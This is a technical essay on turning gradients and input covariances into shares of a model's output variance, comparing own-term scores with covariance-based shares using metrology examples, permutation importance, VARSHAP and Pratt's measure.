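# Gradients as shares of output variance, and how correlated inputs change the shares

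## How a gradient becomes a statement about output variance

A model's output varies because its inputs vary. Sensitivity analysis measures how much of that variation comes from each input. Engineers use it to decide which input to measure with a better instrument, and machine-learning researchers use it to identify which inputs a neural network relies on.

An old method makes a first-order estimate of a model's output variance using only the model's gradient and the variances and covariances of its inputs. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as each input changes. The estimate is a sum, and analysts often read its terms as the inputs' shares of the variance. This reading is straightforward when the inputs are uncorrelated. When they are correlated, some of the terms belong to pairs of inputs, and analysts disagree about what to do with those terms.

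### Variance, covariance and sensitivity

Take a model that predicts the price of a house from its floor area and its number of rooms. Across a collection of houses, floor area has a mean μ, and its variance is the average squared distance from that mean:

Var(x) = E[(x − μ)²]

Here E is the average over all the houses. Squaring keeps positive and negative distances from cancelling, but it also squares the units. The standard deviation σ, the square root of the variance, is in the original units.

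Covariance does the same job for two quantities at once:

Cov(x₁, x₂) = E[(x₁ − μ₁)(x₂ − μ₂)]

A house with more floor area than average usually also has more rooms than average. The two factors then have the same sign, so their product is positive, and so is the covariance. The covariance would be negative if large values of one quantity tended to come with small values of the other. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation ρ, which has no units and lies between −1 and +1. Zero correlation is a weaker condition than independence. For example, if x is symmetric around zero, then x and x² are uncorrelated, even though x determines x².

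The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, so all the variances and covariances fit in one square table, the covariance matrix Σ, with the variances on the diagonal.

The sensitivity of the model f's output to the input xᵢ is the partial derivative gᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is the change in the output per unit change in xᵢ with the other inputs held fixed. In the house example, g₁ is the extra price for one more square metre with the number of rooms unchanged. The sensitivities to all the inputs together form the gradient g.

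A sensitivity alone is a poor measure of importance because it depends on the input's units. For the same houses, recording floor area in square feet instead of square metres makes g₁ almost eleven times smaller. Multiplying by the input's standard deviation removes this dependence. The product gᵢσᵢ is in the output's units and is the change in the output when xᵢ increases by one standard deviation and the other inputs stay fixed.

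That last condition matters because a partial derivative holds the other inputs fixed, whereas correlated inputs tend to vary together in the data.

### From the Taylor expansion to gᵀΣg

A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the model by a flat surface that touches it at one point. Taking the mean of the inputs as that point gives

f(x) ≈ f(μ) + g₁(x₁ − μ₁) + g₂(x₂ − μ₂) + … + gₙ(xₙ − μₙ)

with every gᵢ computed at the mean. For a linear model the two sides are equal. For a curved one they agree near the mean and can part company further out.

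The variance of the right-hand side takes a few lines of algebra. An annex to JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the international guide to measurement uncertainty from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, contains the derivation in the following form. Write dᵢ for the deviation xᵢ − μᵢ. The constant f(μ) does not vary, and each dᵢ averages to zero, so the output's deviation from its own mean is just g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … + gₙdₙ. With two inputs, its square is

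(g₁d₁ + g₂d₂)² = g₁²d₁² + g₂²d₂² + 2g₁g₂d₁d₂

Now average over all cases. The sensitivities are constants and pass through the average unchanged. The average of d₁² is by definition the variance of x₁, and the average of d₁d₂ is by definition the covariance. Hence

Var(y) ≈ g₁²σ₁² + g₂²σ₂² + 2g₁g₂Cov(x₁, x₂)

Nothing in the argument requires the inputs to follow a bell curve, as JCGM points out.

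With n inputs, the same steps produce an own term, gᵢ²σᵢ², for each input i and a cross term, 2gᵢgⱼCov(xᵢ, xⱼ), for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The sum of all these terms is the linearised variance. In matrix notation it is gᵀΣg, which multiplies every entry of the covariance matrix Σ by the sensitivities of its row and its column and adds the results. The cross terms have a factor of 2 because each pair occupies two entries of the matrix.

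An own term is a square times a variance, so it cannot be negative, but a cross term can be, because its sign depends on both sensitivities and the covariance. JCGM gives an example in which a negative covariance makes the output more uncertain. A laboratory uses one standard resistor to determine both a current and a temperature, then computes a quantity P that rises with the current and falls with the temperature. If the laboratory's value for the standard is too high, the current comes out too low and the temperature too high, so the two errors have a negative covariance, but both lower P. Because the sensitivities have opposite signs and the covariance is negative, the cross term is positive and adds to the variance of P.

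The same formula appears in machine learning as a justification for importance scores. *Dynamic Importance Learning using Fisher Information Matrix (FIM) for Nonlinear Dynamic Mapping* (MohammadZadeh Eivaghi and Aliyari Shoorehdeli, 2024) derives the sum of the inputs' own terms from the Taylor expansion and describes each input's relevance score as its share of the output variance. The paper states that this relationship holds for uncorrelated inputs, then gives the longer version with covariances.

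### A running example

The smallest model that shows the difficulty is

y = 2x₁ + x₂

where both inputs have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ. The model is linear, so the linearised variance is the exact variance and no error of approximation can confuse matters. The sensitivities are 2 and 1. The own terms are 2² × 1 = 4 and 1² × 1 = 1, and the cross term is 2 × 2 × 1 × ρ = 4ρ, for a total of 5 + 4ρ.

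| Correlation ρ | Own term of x₁ | Own term of x₂ | Cross term | Variance of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| −0.5 | 4 | 1 | −2 | 3 |

In the first row, the own terms can be read as shares of the variance, with x₁ accounting for 80% and x₂ for 20%. In the second row, the own terms add up to 5, but the variance is 7. In the third row, they add up to more than the variance. The own term of x₁ alone is larger than the variance, and dividing it by the variance would give x₁ a share of 133%.

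That figure is correct. If x₁ varied while x₂ stayed fixed, the output would have a variance of 4. But at ρ = −0.5, a high x₁ tends to come with a low x₂, which cancels part of its effect on the output. The own term of x₁ exceeds the total variance whenever ρ is below −0.25. At ρ = −1, the total falls to 1, a quarter of the own term.

The model and its gradient are the same in all three rows; only the joint distribution of the inputs changes. A share of variance therefore depends on that distribution as well as on the model.

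### Which variation the covariance matrix describes

The derivation works for any covariance matrix Σ, so the analyst chooses what Σ describes. Researchers who apply the formula to neural networks use Σ to describe at least three different things.

One way to set an input's variance is to measure it across a dataset. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (Knittel and Pfister, 2026) studies which earlier parts of a language model drive a given neuron. The neuron's input is a sum of contributions from these parts, and Knittel and Pfister score each part by the variance of its contribution across inputs to the model. The score equals the squared alignment between the part's output and the neuron's weights, times the variance of the part's activation. The alignment serves as the sensitivity, so the score is an own term.

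Another choice is error in the inputs. *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models* (Diamzon and Venturi, 2025) adds random perturbations to a network's input and works out the resulting distribution of the output. This distribution describes how wrong the output could be for a single case, which has little to do with how much cases differ from one another.

The variation can also lie in the model's parameters, which training on limited data leaves uncertain. In *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) take the gradient g with respect to the parameters θ and arrive at gᵀCov[θ]g, known in statistics as the delta method. The parameter covariance of a large language model is impractical to obtain, so they replace it with the identity matrix, which leaves the squared length of the gradient.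 They acknowledge part of the resulting error. Keeping only the diagonal of the covariance matrix Σ introduces what they call a structural error, gᵀ(Σ − Σ_diag)g, which is exactly the sum of the cross terms.

Inputs and parameters can vary at once. Adams and Venturi (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models*, stack the two into one vector. The output covariance then splits into a part from the inputs, a part from the parameters and a part from the covariance between them. *DSP-Reg* (2026), which trains networks to generalise across domains, assumes that the input and parameter perturbations are independent, so the third part is zero. Adams and Venturi cannot assume independence, because their networks take their own predictions as the next input. The same uncertain parameters act at every step, so the input becomes correlated with the parameters even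 if it was not at the start.

The shares depend heavily on which variation in the inputs is considered. Suppose that in the running example the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1 across the dataset, so that x₁ has 80% of the output variance. Suppose the instruments for x₁ and x₂ have uncorrelated errors with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.4. The own terms for measurement error are then 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 for x₁ and 1 × 0.16 = 0.16 for x₂, so x₁ has only 20% of the output variance due to measurement error and x₂ has 80%. The dataset shares help explain why houses differ in predicted price, while the measurement-error shares help decide which instrument to improve when there is money for only one.

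Correlations can change as much as variances. Floor area and number of rooms are correlated across houses, but errors in measuring floor area need not be correlated with errors in counting rooms.

Even within one meaning of variation, the result depends on the data used to estimate Σ. Grünefeld and colleagues fine-tuned a single text classifier on twenty newsgroups, then estimated its parameter covariance several times, each time from one topical subset of the data. They compared the resulting uncertainties with those from the full data, on a scale where 1 means agreement up to a common factor. The estimate from the "talk" groups gave 0.32 on texts from those groups and 1.88 on texts from the computing groups. The estimate from the computing groups gave 0.28 on computing texts and 1.88 on "talk" texts. These figures describe total uncertainties, not shares, but shares are computed from the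 same products of gradients and covariances. Direct evidence about shares comes from work on Sobol' indices, a family of variance shares that does not rely on linearisation. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) cites an earlier finding that changing the distributions of single inputs can change the order in which the indices rank them.

### The law of propagation of uncertainty

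The formula is much older than neural networks. In metrology, the science of measurement, it is the standard way to work out the uncertainty of a result that depends on several measured quantities. Ku (1966), in *Notes on the Use of Propagation of Error Formulas*, described it as a tool that physical scientists had used for many years, although an adequate reference was hard to find. JCGM's 2008 guide, a lightly corrected version of a 1995 text, now serves as that reference. JCGM calls the formula the "law of propagation of uncertainty" and gives one form for uncorrelated inputs (clause 5.1) and another for correlated inputs (clause 5.2). In the guide, a sensitivity is called a "sensitivity coefficient", and a standard deviation that expresses doubt about a value is called a "standard uncertainty".

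The law remains one of two principal methods in JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), a newer introduction to the same series of documents. The other is Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the model on many random inputs and also serves as a check on the linear formula. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, have adopted the principles of the series in their standards. The introduction also warns against unjustified simplifications, such as leaving out the dependencies between inputs.

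An example in Clause 5.2 shows how large an error that omission can cause. A laboratory connects ten resistors of nominally 1,000 Ω each in series to make a 10,000 Ω reference, and it needs to know the reference's uncertainty. It has calibrated all ten against the same standard resistor, which has a standard uncertainty of 0.1 Ω. The comparisons add negligible uncertainty, so each of the ten also has a standard uncertainty of 0.1 Ω.

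The total resistance is the sum of the ten resistances, so every sensitivity is 1. Each own term is 0.1² = 0.01 Ω², and the ten add up to 0.1 Ω². An error in the standard shifts all ten calibrated values by the same amount in the same direction, so every pair has correlation +1. Each of the 45 pairs has a cross term of 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 Ω², and together they add 0.9 Ω². The variance is therefore 1 Ω², of which the own terms supply a tenth, and the standard uncertainty is 1 Ω. Leaving out the cross terms gives √0.1, or about 0.32 Ω, which JCGM presents as the incorrect answer.

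This can also happen when the correlation is imperfect. In an annex, JCGM gives the comparisons some uncertainty of their own. When that uncertainty is as large as the standard's, the correlation between any two resistors drops to 0.5. Each resistor then has a variance of 0.02 Ω², and the own terms add up to 0.2 Ω². The covariances come entirely from the standard, so the cross terms still add up to 0.9 Ω². The own terms now supply 18% of the total variance of 1.1 Ω².

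Small correlations can still produce large cross terms, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of inputs. For n inputs with equal variances, equal sensitivities and a common correlation r, the cross terms together are (n − 1)r times as large as the own terms together. With a thousand inputs, a correlation of 0.01, which most analysts would dismiss as noise, makes the cross terms about ten times as large as the own terms. This is an unfavourable case and probably not a typical one, since sensitivities of mixed sign would cancel much of the effect.

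Metrologists mostly need the total variance, and the law gives it whether or not it can be attributed to particular inputs. For uncorrelated inputs, JCGM also interprets each input's own term as the output variance that the input's variance generates. For inputs that all have a correlation of +1, such as the resistors, the guide has a similar interpretation for standard uncertainties, which add directly, so each resistor contributes 0.1 Ω to the total of 1 Ω. For cases between these two, clause 5.2 gives a formula for the sum but no rule for dividing it. The guide also lets the laboratory avoid the covariances by treating the common standard as a separate input, but that changes the set of inputs among which the variance would be divided.

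Symmetry justifies giving ten identical resistors equal shares of the output variance, but the two inputs in the running example are not symmetric. At ρ = 0.5, their own terms contribute 5 of the 7 units of variance, and the cross terms contribute the other 2 because x₁ and x₂ are correlated. At ρ = −0.5, the cross terms subtract 2 units. Dividing the cross terms between x₁ and x₂ therefore requires a rule other than symmetry.

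## The view that an input's share is its own squared sensitivity times its variance

The simplest rule for dividing the cross terms is to give them to nobody. Each input gets its own term, gᵢ²σᵢ², divided by a total, and the result is the input's own-term score. There are two natural totals. One is the sum of all the own terms:

gᵢ²σᵢ² / (g₁²σ₁² + … + gₙ²σₙ²)

The other is the full linearised variance, cross terms included:

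gᵢ²σᵢ² / gᵀΣg

When the inputs are uncorrelated, the totals are equal and so are the scores. In the running example, y = 2x₁ + x₂, the own terms are always 4 and 1. The scores for x₁ and x₂ are as follows.

| Correlation ρ | Divided by the sum of own terms | Divided by the full variance | Sum of the scores in the third column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 80% and 20% | 57% and 14% | 71% |
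| −0.5 | 80% and 20% | 133% and 33% | 167% |

Dividing each own term by the sum of own terms gives scores that add up to 100% at any correlation. But that sum is 5, which equals the variance of y only when ρ = 0. In a linear model, the sum of own terms is the variance the output would have if the inputs kept their variances but were uncorrelated, as they would be, approximately, if each column of the data were shuffled separately. The 80% is x₁'s share of the output variance in the shuffled data.

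Dividing by the full variance measures shares against the actual total, but leaves a remainder that comes from the cross terms. The remainder is 29% at ρ = 0.5 and −67% at ρ = −0.5. For the ten resistors that share a calibration standard, each resistor's own term is 10% of the sum of own terms but only 1% of the full variance, so 90% of the variance is not assigned to any single resistor.

The choice of total does not affect the ranking of the inputs, because each input's squared sensitivity times its variance is divided by the same total.

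Sensitivity analysts also use the signed square root of the score, αᵢ = gᵢσᵢ/σ_y, called the sigma-normalised derivative. Cooke, Kurowicka and Meilijson, in *Linearization of Local Probabilistic Sensitivity via Sample Re-Weighting*, show that the squares of the αᵢ add up to 1 if the model is linear and the inputs are uncorrelated. They attribute a sum below 1 to dependence between inputs or to higher-order terms that the linear approximation leaves out. Dependence can also push the sum above 1, as in the last row of the table. In the uncorrelated linear case, αᵢ equals the correlation between the input and the output. This equality fails when the inputs are correlated. At ρ = 0.5, for example, α₁ is 0.76, while the correlation between x₁ and y is 0.94.

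### Why the variance belongs in the numerator

A sensitivity depends on the input's units. If an analyst records a length in millimetres instead of metres, its sensitivity becomes a thousand times smaller and the square of that sensitivity a million times smaller. The variance becomes a million times larger, so the product of the squared sensitivity and the variance, the own term, stays the same.

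The variance matters even when all inputs have the same units. UQTestFuns' *Saltelli Linear Function*, a page from a Python library of test problems, describes a model that adds up its inputs, so every sensitivity is 1. In the version with six independent inputs, each input has three times the range of the previous one and therefore nine times the variance. The sixth input accounts for 88.9% of the output variance and the first for 0.0015%, whereas squared sensitivities alone would give every input a share of one sixth.

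MohammadZadeh Eivaghi and Aliyari Shoorehdeli omit the input's variance from their printed formula for the normalised relevance score, which is (∂f/∂xᵢ)² / Var(y). This is probably a slip, because the variance formula just above it includes that factor. As printed, the score has the units of 1/xᵢ² and can take any non-negative value, so it is not a proportion. The omission makes no difference if the analyst has first rescaled every input to a variance of 1, as in the running example, because the missing factor is then 1.

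### Saliency and gradient times input

The own-term score resembles saliency and gradient times input, two older tools for explaining a single prediction of a neural network. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines saliency as the partial derivative at the data point, with or without its sign. Gradient times input multiplies that derivative by the input's value, giving xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

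Saliency and gradient times input can rank inputs in opposite orders. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a client's capital after ten years is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. Saliency ranks x₂ first, because an extra dollar there returns almost ten times as much. But if the client has put $100,000 into x₁ and $1,000 into x₂, gradient times input attributes $105,000 of the final capital to x₁ and only $10,000 to x₂. Ancona and colleagues call saliency a local attribution, useful for deciding what to change, and gradient times input a global one, useful for explaining where the output came from.

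Variance shares measure how much each input contributes to differences between clients. Suppose that across all clients the two amounts are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of $10,000 for x₁ and $2,000 for x₂. The products gᵢσᵢ are then $10,500 and $20,000, and the own-term scores are 22% and 78%. The first investment supplied most of this client's capital, but it explains little of the variation in clients' final amounts.

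In a linear model, gradient times input becomes gᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) when each input is measured from its mean instead of from zero. The average of its square over the dataset is gᵢ²σᵢ², which is exactly the own term.

### What the own term measures in a linear model

The best argument for the score is that a simple experiment, mean ablation, yields the own term. The experiment replaces one input by its mean in every case, leaves the other inputs as they are, and records how far the output moves. Knittel and Pfister use it to test their scores for neurons. In a linear model the output moves by gᵢ(μᵢ − xᵢ). The other inputs contribute the same amount before and after, so they and their correlations with xᵢ drop out of the difference. The mean squared change is therefore gᵢ²σᵢ², which is the own term. In the running example it is 4 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, whatever ρ is.

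An input's own term is the mean squared change in the output when that input is replaced by its mean. When inputs are correlated, this can differ from the change in the output's variance. At ρ = −0.5, replacing x₂ by its mean raises the variance of y from 3 to 4. At ρ = 0.5, replacing x₁ by its mean cuts the variance from 7 to 1, a drop of 6, although the own term of x₁ is 4.

A similar experiment replaces xᵢ with a random draw xᵢ′ from the same distribution, independent of everything else. The output changes by gᵢ(xᵢ′ − xᵢ). Since the two values are independent, their difference has variance 2σᵢ², so the mean squared change in the output is 2gᵢ²σᵢ², twice the input's own term.

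Data scientists run nearly the same experiment when they compute permutation importance, a score first proposed for random forests. They shuffle one column of the data and measure how much the model's squared prediction error grows. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, prove that for a linear model with jointly normal inputs and target, the error grows by 2gᵢ²σᵢ², which does not include the covariances between inputs. Their result extends to curved models that are sums of one function per input, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, where the importance of xᵢ is twice the variance of fᵢ(xᵢ). The own term, gᵢ²σᵢ², is the first-order approximation of that variance. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the matching formula, also without covariances, for any linear model fitted by least squares.

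The score also has practical advantages. It is never negative, so there are no negative shares to interpret. An input the model ignores has a sensitivity of zero and therefore a score of zero, however strongly it is correlated with an input the model uses. Every input that a linear model does use gets a positive score, even a suppressor variable, which is unrelated to the target and helps only by cancelling noise in another input. In a curved model, a score of zero is weaker evidence that the model ignores the input. As Sarpong and Commey point out, the gradient can be close to zero where the function is locally flat, even if a larger change in the input would alter the prediction substantially.

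This calculation also takes little compute. A single forward and backward pass gives a network's sensitivities to all its inputs, whereas ablation needs a new forward pass for every input or group of inputs. Ancona and colleagues cite a perturbation method that can take hours for a single image. Finding the gradient at the mean takes one backward pass in total, and averaging squared gradients over a dataset takes one per data point. The variances can be computed from the data without running the model.

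### An argument from axioms

Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025), in *VARSHAP*, derive the same quantity differently. Their method explains one prediction at a time by adding random noise to the inputs and measuring how much the output's variance falls when one input returns to its actual value. The fall can depend on which other inputs already have their actual values, so the method averages it over every combination of those inputs, using weights from the Shapley value, a game-theory rule for dividing a joint payoff among players.

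They derive the use of variance from a few conditions. Adding a constant to every output should not change the attributions, so only deviations from the mean output can count. Some continuous function d then has to turn each deviation into an amount of importance. They require that d(0) = 0, that d treats positive and negative deviations alike, and that it is additive: for two independent deviations, the average of d for their sum must equal the sum of their separate averages. Take one deviation that is +s or −s with equal probability and another that is +t or −t. Additivity then gives

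[d(s + t) + d(s − t)] / 2 = d(s) + d(t)

Setting s = t gives d(2t) = 4d(t), and repeating the argument gives d(kt) = k²d(t) for every whole number k. If d is continuous and d(1) = 1 by convention, the only solution is d(x) = x². The absolute value is not additive in this way. Two independent deviations of ±1 each have an average absolute value of 1, but their sum is 2, 0, 0 or −2, which has an average absolute value of 1 instead of 2.

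With independent noise and a linear model, returning xᵢ to its actual value removes gᵢ²σᵢ² from the variance, regardless of which other inputs have already been returned to theirs. The average is therefore the same amount, so the attribution equals the own term, gᵢ²σᵢ². Gajewski and colleagues give it a minus sign because they record the change in variance, which is a decrease. If the model is a sum of one function per input, each input's attribution is the variance of its function, which is half its permutation importance under the same noise.

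The axioms justify squaring the deviations but not dropping the cross terms. The cross terms vanish because the method draws each input's noise independently, with a variance proportional to that input's variance in the training data. Correlated noise would bring the cross terms back. Gajewski and colleagues acknowledge that independent noise is a simplification and suggest using conditional distributions to handle correlated inputs better.

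The VARSHAP experiments mainly support keeping the noise close to the data point. They compare VARSHAP with SHAP, a widely used method that fills in missing inputs with values from the whole dataset. One experiment simulates three groups of patients and then changes the rule that generates outcomes for the third group only. At the centre of the first group, where the rule is unchanged, SHAP's attributions change, and one turns from positive to negative, while VARSHAP's stay roughly the same. On a benchmark with three real datasets, VARSHAP's best settings had an average rank of 3.39 among eight configurations, against 3.74 for the better SHAP configuration. VARSHAP's advantage was clearest in the simplicity of its explanations, while SHAP did better on several tests of whether the attributions match the model's behaviour. None of these comparisons varies the correlation between inputs, so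 they provide little evidence about whether the cross terms matter.

### Combinations of inputs that never occur

Mean ablation, resampling and independent noise all change one input and leave the others alone. If the inputs are correlated, this produces combinations of values that do not exist. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. A milder example is a house with the floor area of a mansion and a single room.

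Hooker and Mentch simulated data from a linear rule with ten inputs, five of which had the same coefficient of 1, and trained random forests and small neural networks on 2,000 cases at a time. Permutation importance ranked the inputs correctly when they were all independent. But when two of the five had a correlation of 0.9, it ranked those two above the other three in the forests and networks, and often above an input with a coefficient of 1.2. The ranking stayed correct for linear models. Hooker and Mentch attribute the error to extrapolation. Shuffling produces combinations of the two correlated inputs in regions where the model had no training data, and a flexible model's predictions can be far from the true rule there.

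A gradient is less exposed to this problem because it measures an infinitesimal change and never requires a prediction for a pregnant man. But the own term still extends the slope at one point over a whole standard deviation with the other inputs fixed, and strongly correlated data contain few cases from which a model could learn that slope. If ρ = 1 and x₁ always equals x₂, the models 2x₁ + x₂ and 3x₁ give identical predictions on every case in the data, but the own-term score of x₁ is 80% in the first model and 100% in the second.

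Defenders of the score can reply that this is correct because the score describes the function, not the data. The two models are different functions and would behave differently if x₁ and x₂ ever stopped varying together. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two ways of removing an input. The interventional way replaces it regardless of the other inputs, and the conditional way averages over the values that are plausible given the remaining inputs. The two agree in general only when the inputs are independent. The own term is interventional. In the running example at ρ = 0.5, raising x₁ by one unit with x₂ fixed raises y by 2. In the data, when x₁ is one unit higher, x₂ tends to be half a unit higher, so y tends to be 2.5 higher. Both numbers are correct, and someone debugging the model may well want the interventional one.

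The reply is correct for a linear model with known coefficients, but it overstates how independent the score is of the data. The variances σᵢ² come from the data, so the score uses the diagonal of the covariance matrix and ignores the rest. A trained model's sensitivities also come from the data, and they depend on the correlations that the score leaves out.

Gregorutti and colleagues work this out for a linear model whose inputs and target all have variance 1. If two inputs each have covariance τ with the target and correlation c with each other, each gets a coefficient of τ/(1 + c), and its own term is the square of that coefficient. Raising c from 0 to 0.9 cuts the own terms to about 28% of what they were, although each input's covariance with the target is unchanged. An input with a smaller covariance with the target can then have a larger own term than either of the pair. For example,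 if τ is 0.6, c is 0.8, and a third input independent of the pair has a covariance of 0.4 with the target, the own terms are 0.11 for each of the pair and 0.16 for the third input.

An analyst who used these scores to choose which inputs to drop might discard both members of the pair and lose the best predictor. Gregorutti and colleagues recommend removing inputs one at a time and recomputing the importances after each removal. Once one of the pair is removed, the other's coefficient rises to 0.6 and its own term rises to 0.36, more than twice that of the third input.

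## The view that covariance should be charged to the inputs, sign included

Own-term scores leave the cross terms unassigned. The obvious alternative is to split each cross term equally between the two inputs that produce it, keeping its sign. The cross term for inputs i and j is 2gᵢgⱼCov(xᵢ, xⱼ), so input i's score is its own term, gᵢ²σᵢ², plus gᵢgⱼCov(xᵢ, xⱼ) for every other input j.

All of these amounts contain the factor gᵢ. Taking it out leaves

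g₁Cov(xᵢ, x₁) + g₂Cov(xᵢ, x₂) + … + gₙCov(xᵢ, xₙ)

which is the i-th entry of the vector Σg. In a linear model it is also the covariance between xᵢ and the output, because the output is a constant plus g₁x₁ + … + gₙxₙ. Dividing by the linearised variance gives the signed covariance share:

gᵢ(Σg)ᵢ / gᵀΣg = gᵢCov(xᵢ, y) / Var(y)

The numerators gᵢ(Σg)ᵢ add up to gᵀΣg, so the shares add up to 1. Dutfoy (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis*, derives the same formula from the Taylor expansion and calls the result an importance factor. Haufe's activation patterns, a tool for interpreting linear models, use the same covariances (Σg)ᵢ without multiplying them by the sensitivities gᵢ.

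In the running example, y = 2x₁ + x₂, the numerators are 4 + 2ρ for x₁ and 1 + 2ρ for x₂.

| Correlation ρ | Variance of y | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 7 | 71% | 29% |
| −0.5 | 3 | 100% | 0% |
| −0.8 | 1.8 | 133% | −33% |

At ρ = −0.5, the share of x₂ is zero, even though the model always adds x₂ to the output. At lower correlations, the share is negative.

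### Why half of each cross term

The argument for splitting the cross term equally is based on how the variance responds when the contributions change size. One could instead assign two thirds of the cross term to x₁, because one unit of x₁ moves the output twice as far as one unit of x₂.

Multiply the contribution of x₁ by t₁ and that of x₂ by t₂. The variance becomes

V = 4t₁² + t₂² + 4ρt₁t₂

Each term contains two factors of t, so multiplying both t₁ and t₂ by k multiplies V by k². Differentiating with respect to k and then setting k = 1 gives

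t₁ ∂V/∂t₁ + t₂ ∂V/∂t₂ = 2V

This is Euler's theorem for a quadratic function. At t₁ = t₂ = 1, half of ∂V/∂t₁ is 4 + 2ρ and half of ∂V/∂t₂ is 1 + 2ρ. These are the numerators of the two shares. With n inputs and every t equal to 1, half of ∂V/∂tᵢ is gᵢCov(xᵢ, y).

Shrinking an input's deviations by 1%, with all correlations unchanged, therefore lowers the output variance by about 2% times the input's share. At ρ = 0.5, x₁'s share is 71%, so the variance falls by about 1.4%.

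Colini-Baldeschi, Scarsini and Vaccari (2016), in *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value*, derive the same split from game theory. Suppose the contributions gᵢxᵢ are added to a sum one at a time. Each new contribution changes the variance of the sum by its own variance plus its whole cross term with every contribution already there. Across all possible orders, each other contribution comes first half of the time, so the average change includes half of each cross term. The result does not depend on the shape of the inputs' distribution. *Portfolio risk allocation through Shapley value* (2021) applies it to investments, where a holding's share of the portfolio variance is its covariance with the whole portfolio. Shapley effects also average over orders, but the inputs become known one at a time instead of being added to a sum, so correlated inputs generally get different shares than they do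 under this split.

### Pratt's measure

Statisticians have argued about this quantity for decades. *High-dimensional regression and variable selection using CAR scores* (Zuber and Strimmer, 2010) traces it to Hoffman in 1960 and to a defence by Pratt in 1987. Pratt's measure multiplies an input's standardised regression coefficient, gᵢσᵢ/σ_y, by the correlation between the input and the target, Cov(xᵢ, y)/(σᵢσ_y). The σᵢ cancels, leaving gᵢCov(xᵢ, y)/Var(y). These products add up to R², the fraction of the target's variance that the regression explains, which is usually less than 1. Dividing each product by R² gives that input's share of the explained variance.

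Pratt derived the measure from axioms. Thomas, Zhu and colleagues (2008) write in *On Measuring the Relative Importance of Explanatory Variables in a Logistic Regression* that the axioms rest largely on symmetry and on invariance to linear transformations, and that no other measure satisfies them. With Pratt's measure, the importance of a group of inputs is the sum of its members' importances, which is not true of other common measures.

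Thomas and colleagues also describe a geometric version. Across N cases, each input's contribution is an arrow in N-dimensional space, and the arrows add up to the arrow of the fitted outputs. An input's share is the length of its arrow along the direction of this total, divided by the total's length, and it is negative if the arrow points against the total. The parts of the arrows perpendicular to the total add up to zero.

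Thomas and colleagues used this picture to extend the measure to logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome. They studied 202 firms on the Toronto Stock Exchange, 95 of which had shares with reduced voting rights, and asked which of three governance factors best distinguished those 95 from the rest. Suppression of shareholders' interests got 67% of the explained variance, dispersion of ownership 23% and board independence 10%. Another definition of explained variance gave 50%, 37% and 13%. The two definitions agreed almost exactly on 50,000 simulated firms, so they attribute the gap to the small sample. They prefer the definition that was more stable.

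Pratt's measure has many critics. Zuber and Strimmer credit it with adding up to the explained variance, but list as "severe defects" that it can be negative and that its connection to the original prediction equation is unclear. They add that most authors discourage its use. *On Variable Importance in Linear Regression* (Thomas, Hughes and Zumbo, 1998) examines Bring's complaint that the measure gives "counterintuitive" results, and *In defense of Pratt's variable importance axioms* (Thomas, Kwan and Zumbo, 2018) answers another critic, Grömping. The choice of measure does not always matter much. In *Investigating the 'old boy network' using latent space models* (2021), Pratt's measure gave much the same results as one that averages over the orders in which inputs can be added.

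### Structural and correlative parts

Sensitivity analysts derived the same share differently, and they usually report it in two parts. In *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011), Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur credit Xu and Gertner with first separating an input's correlated and uncorrelated contributions, though only for linear models. Li, Rabitz and colleagues extended this separation to nonlinear models in *Global sensitivity analysis for systems with independent and/or correlated inputs*.

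They write the model as a sum of component functions, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) and so on. The components add up to y apart from a constant, so their covariances with y add up to Var(y). Each covariance is the component's own variance plus its covariance with the other components. Divided by Var(y), these two parts are the structural and correlative contributions. In a linear model, the structural contribution is the own-term score with Var(y) as the denominator, and the correlative contribution is half of the input's cross terms divided by Var(y).

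| Correlation ρ | x₁: structural and correlative | x₂: structural and correlative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57% + 14% | 14% + 14% |
| −0.5 | 133% − 33% | 33% − 33% |
| −0.8 | 222% − 89% | 56% − 89% |

ANCOVA (analysis of covariance) indices follow the same scheme. *Use the ANCOVA indices*, a page from the open-source software library OpenTURNS, works through y = 4x₁ + 5x₂ with a correlation of about 0.3. The indices are 0.41 and 0.59, with uncorrelated parts of 0.30 and 0.48. The correlated part is 0.11 for both inputs, as the equal split requires. In this model, the index of x₁ becomes negative when the correlation is below −0.8, although the page gives the theoretical range of the indices as 0 to 1.

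Reporting the structural and correlative parts separately shows how much of a share depends on the inputs continuing to vary together. Each of the ten resistors, for example, has a 10% share, with 1% structural and 9% correlative. A laboratory that saw only the 10% could not tell that nearly all of it comes from the shared calibration standard.

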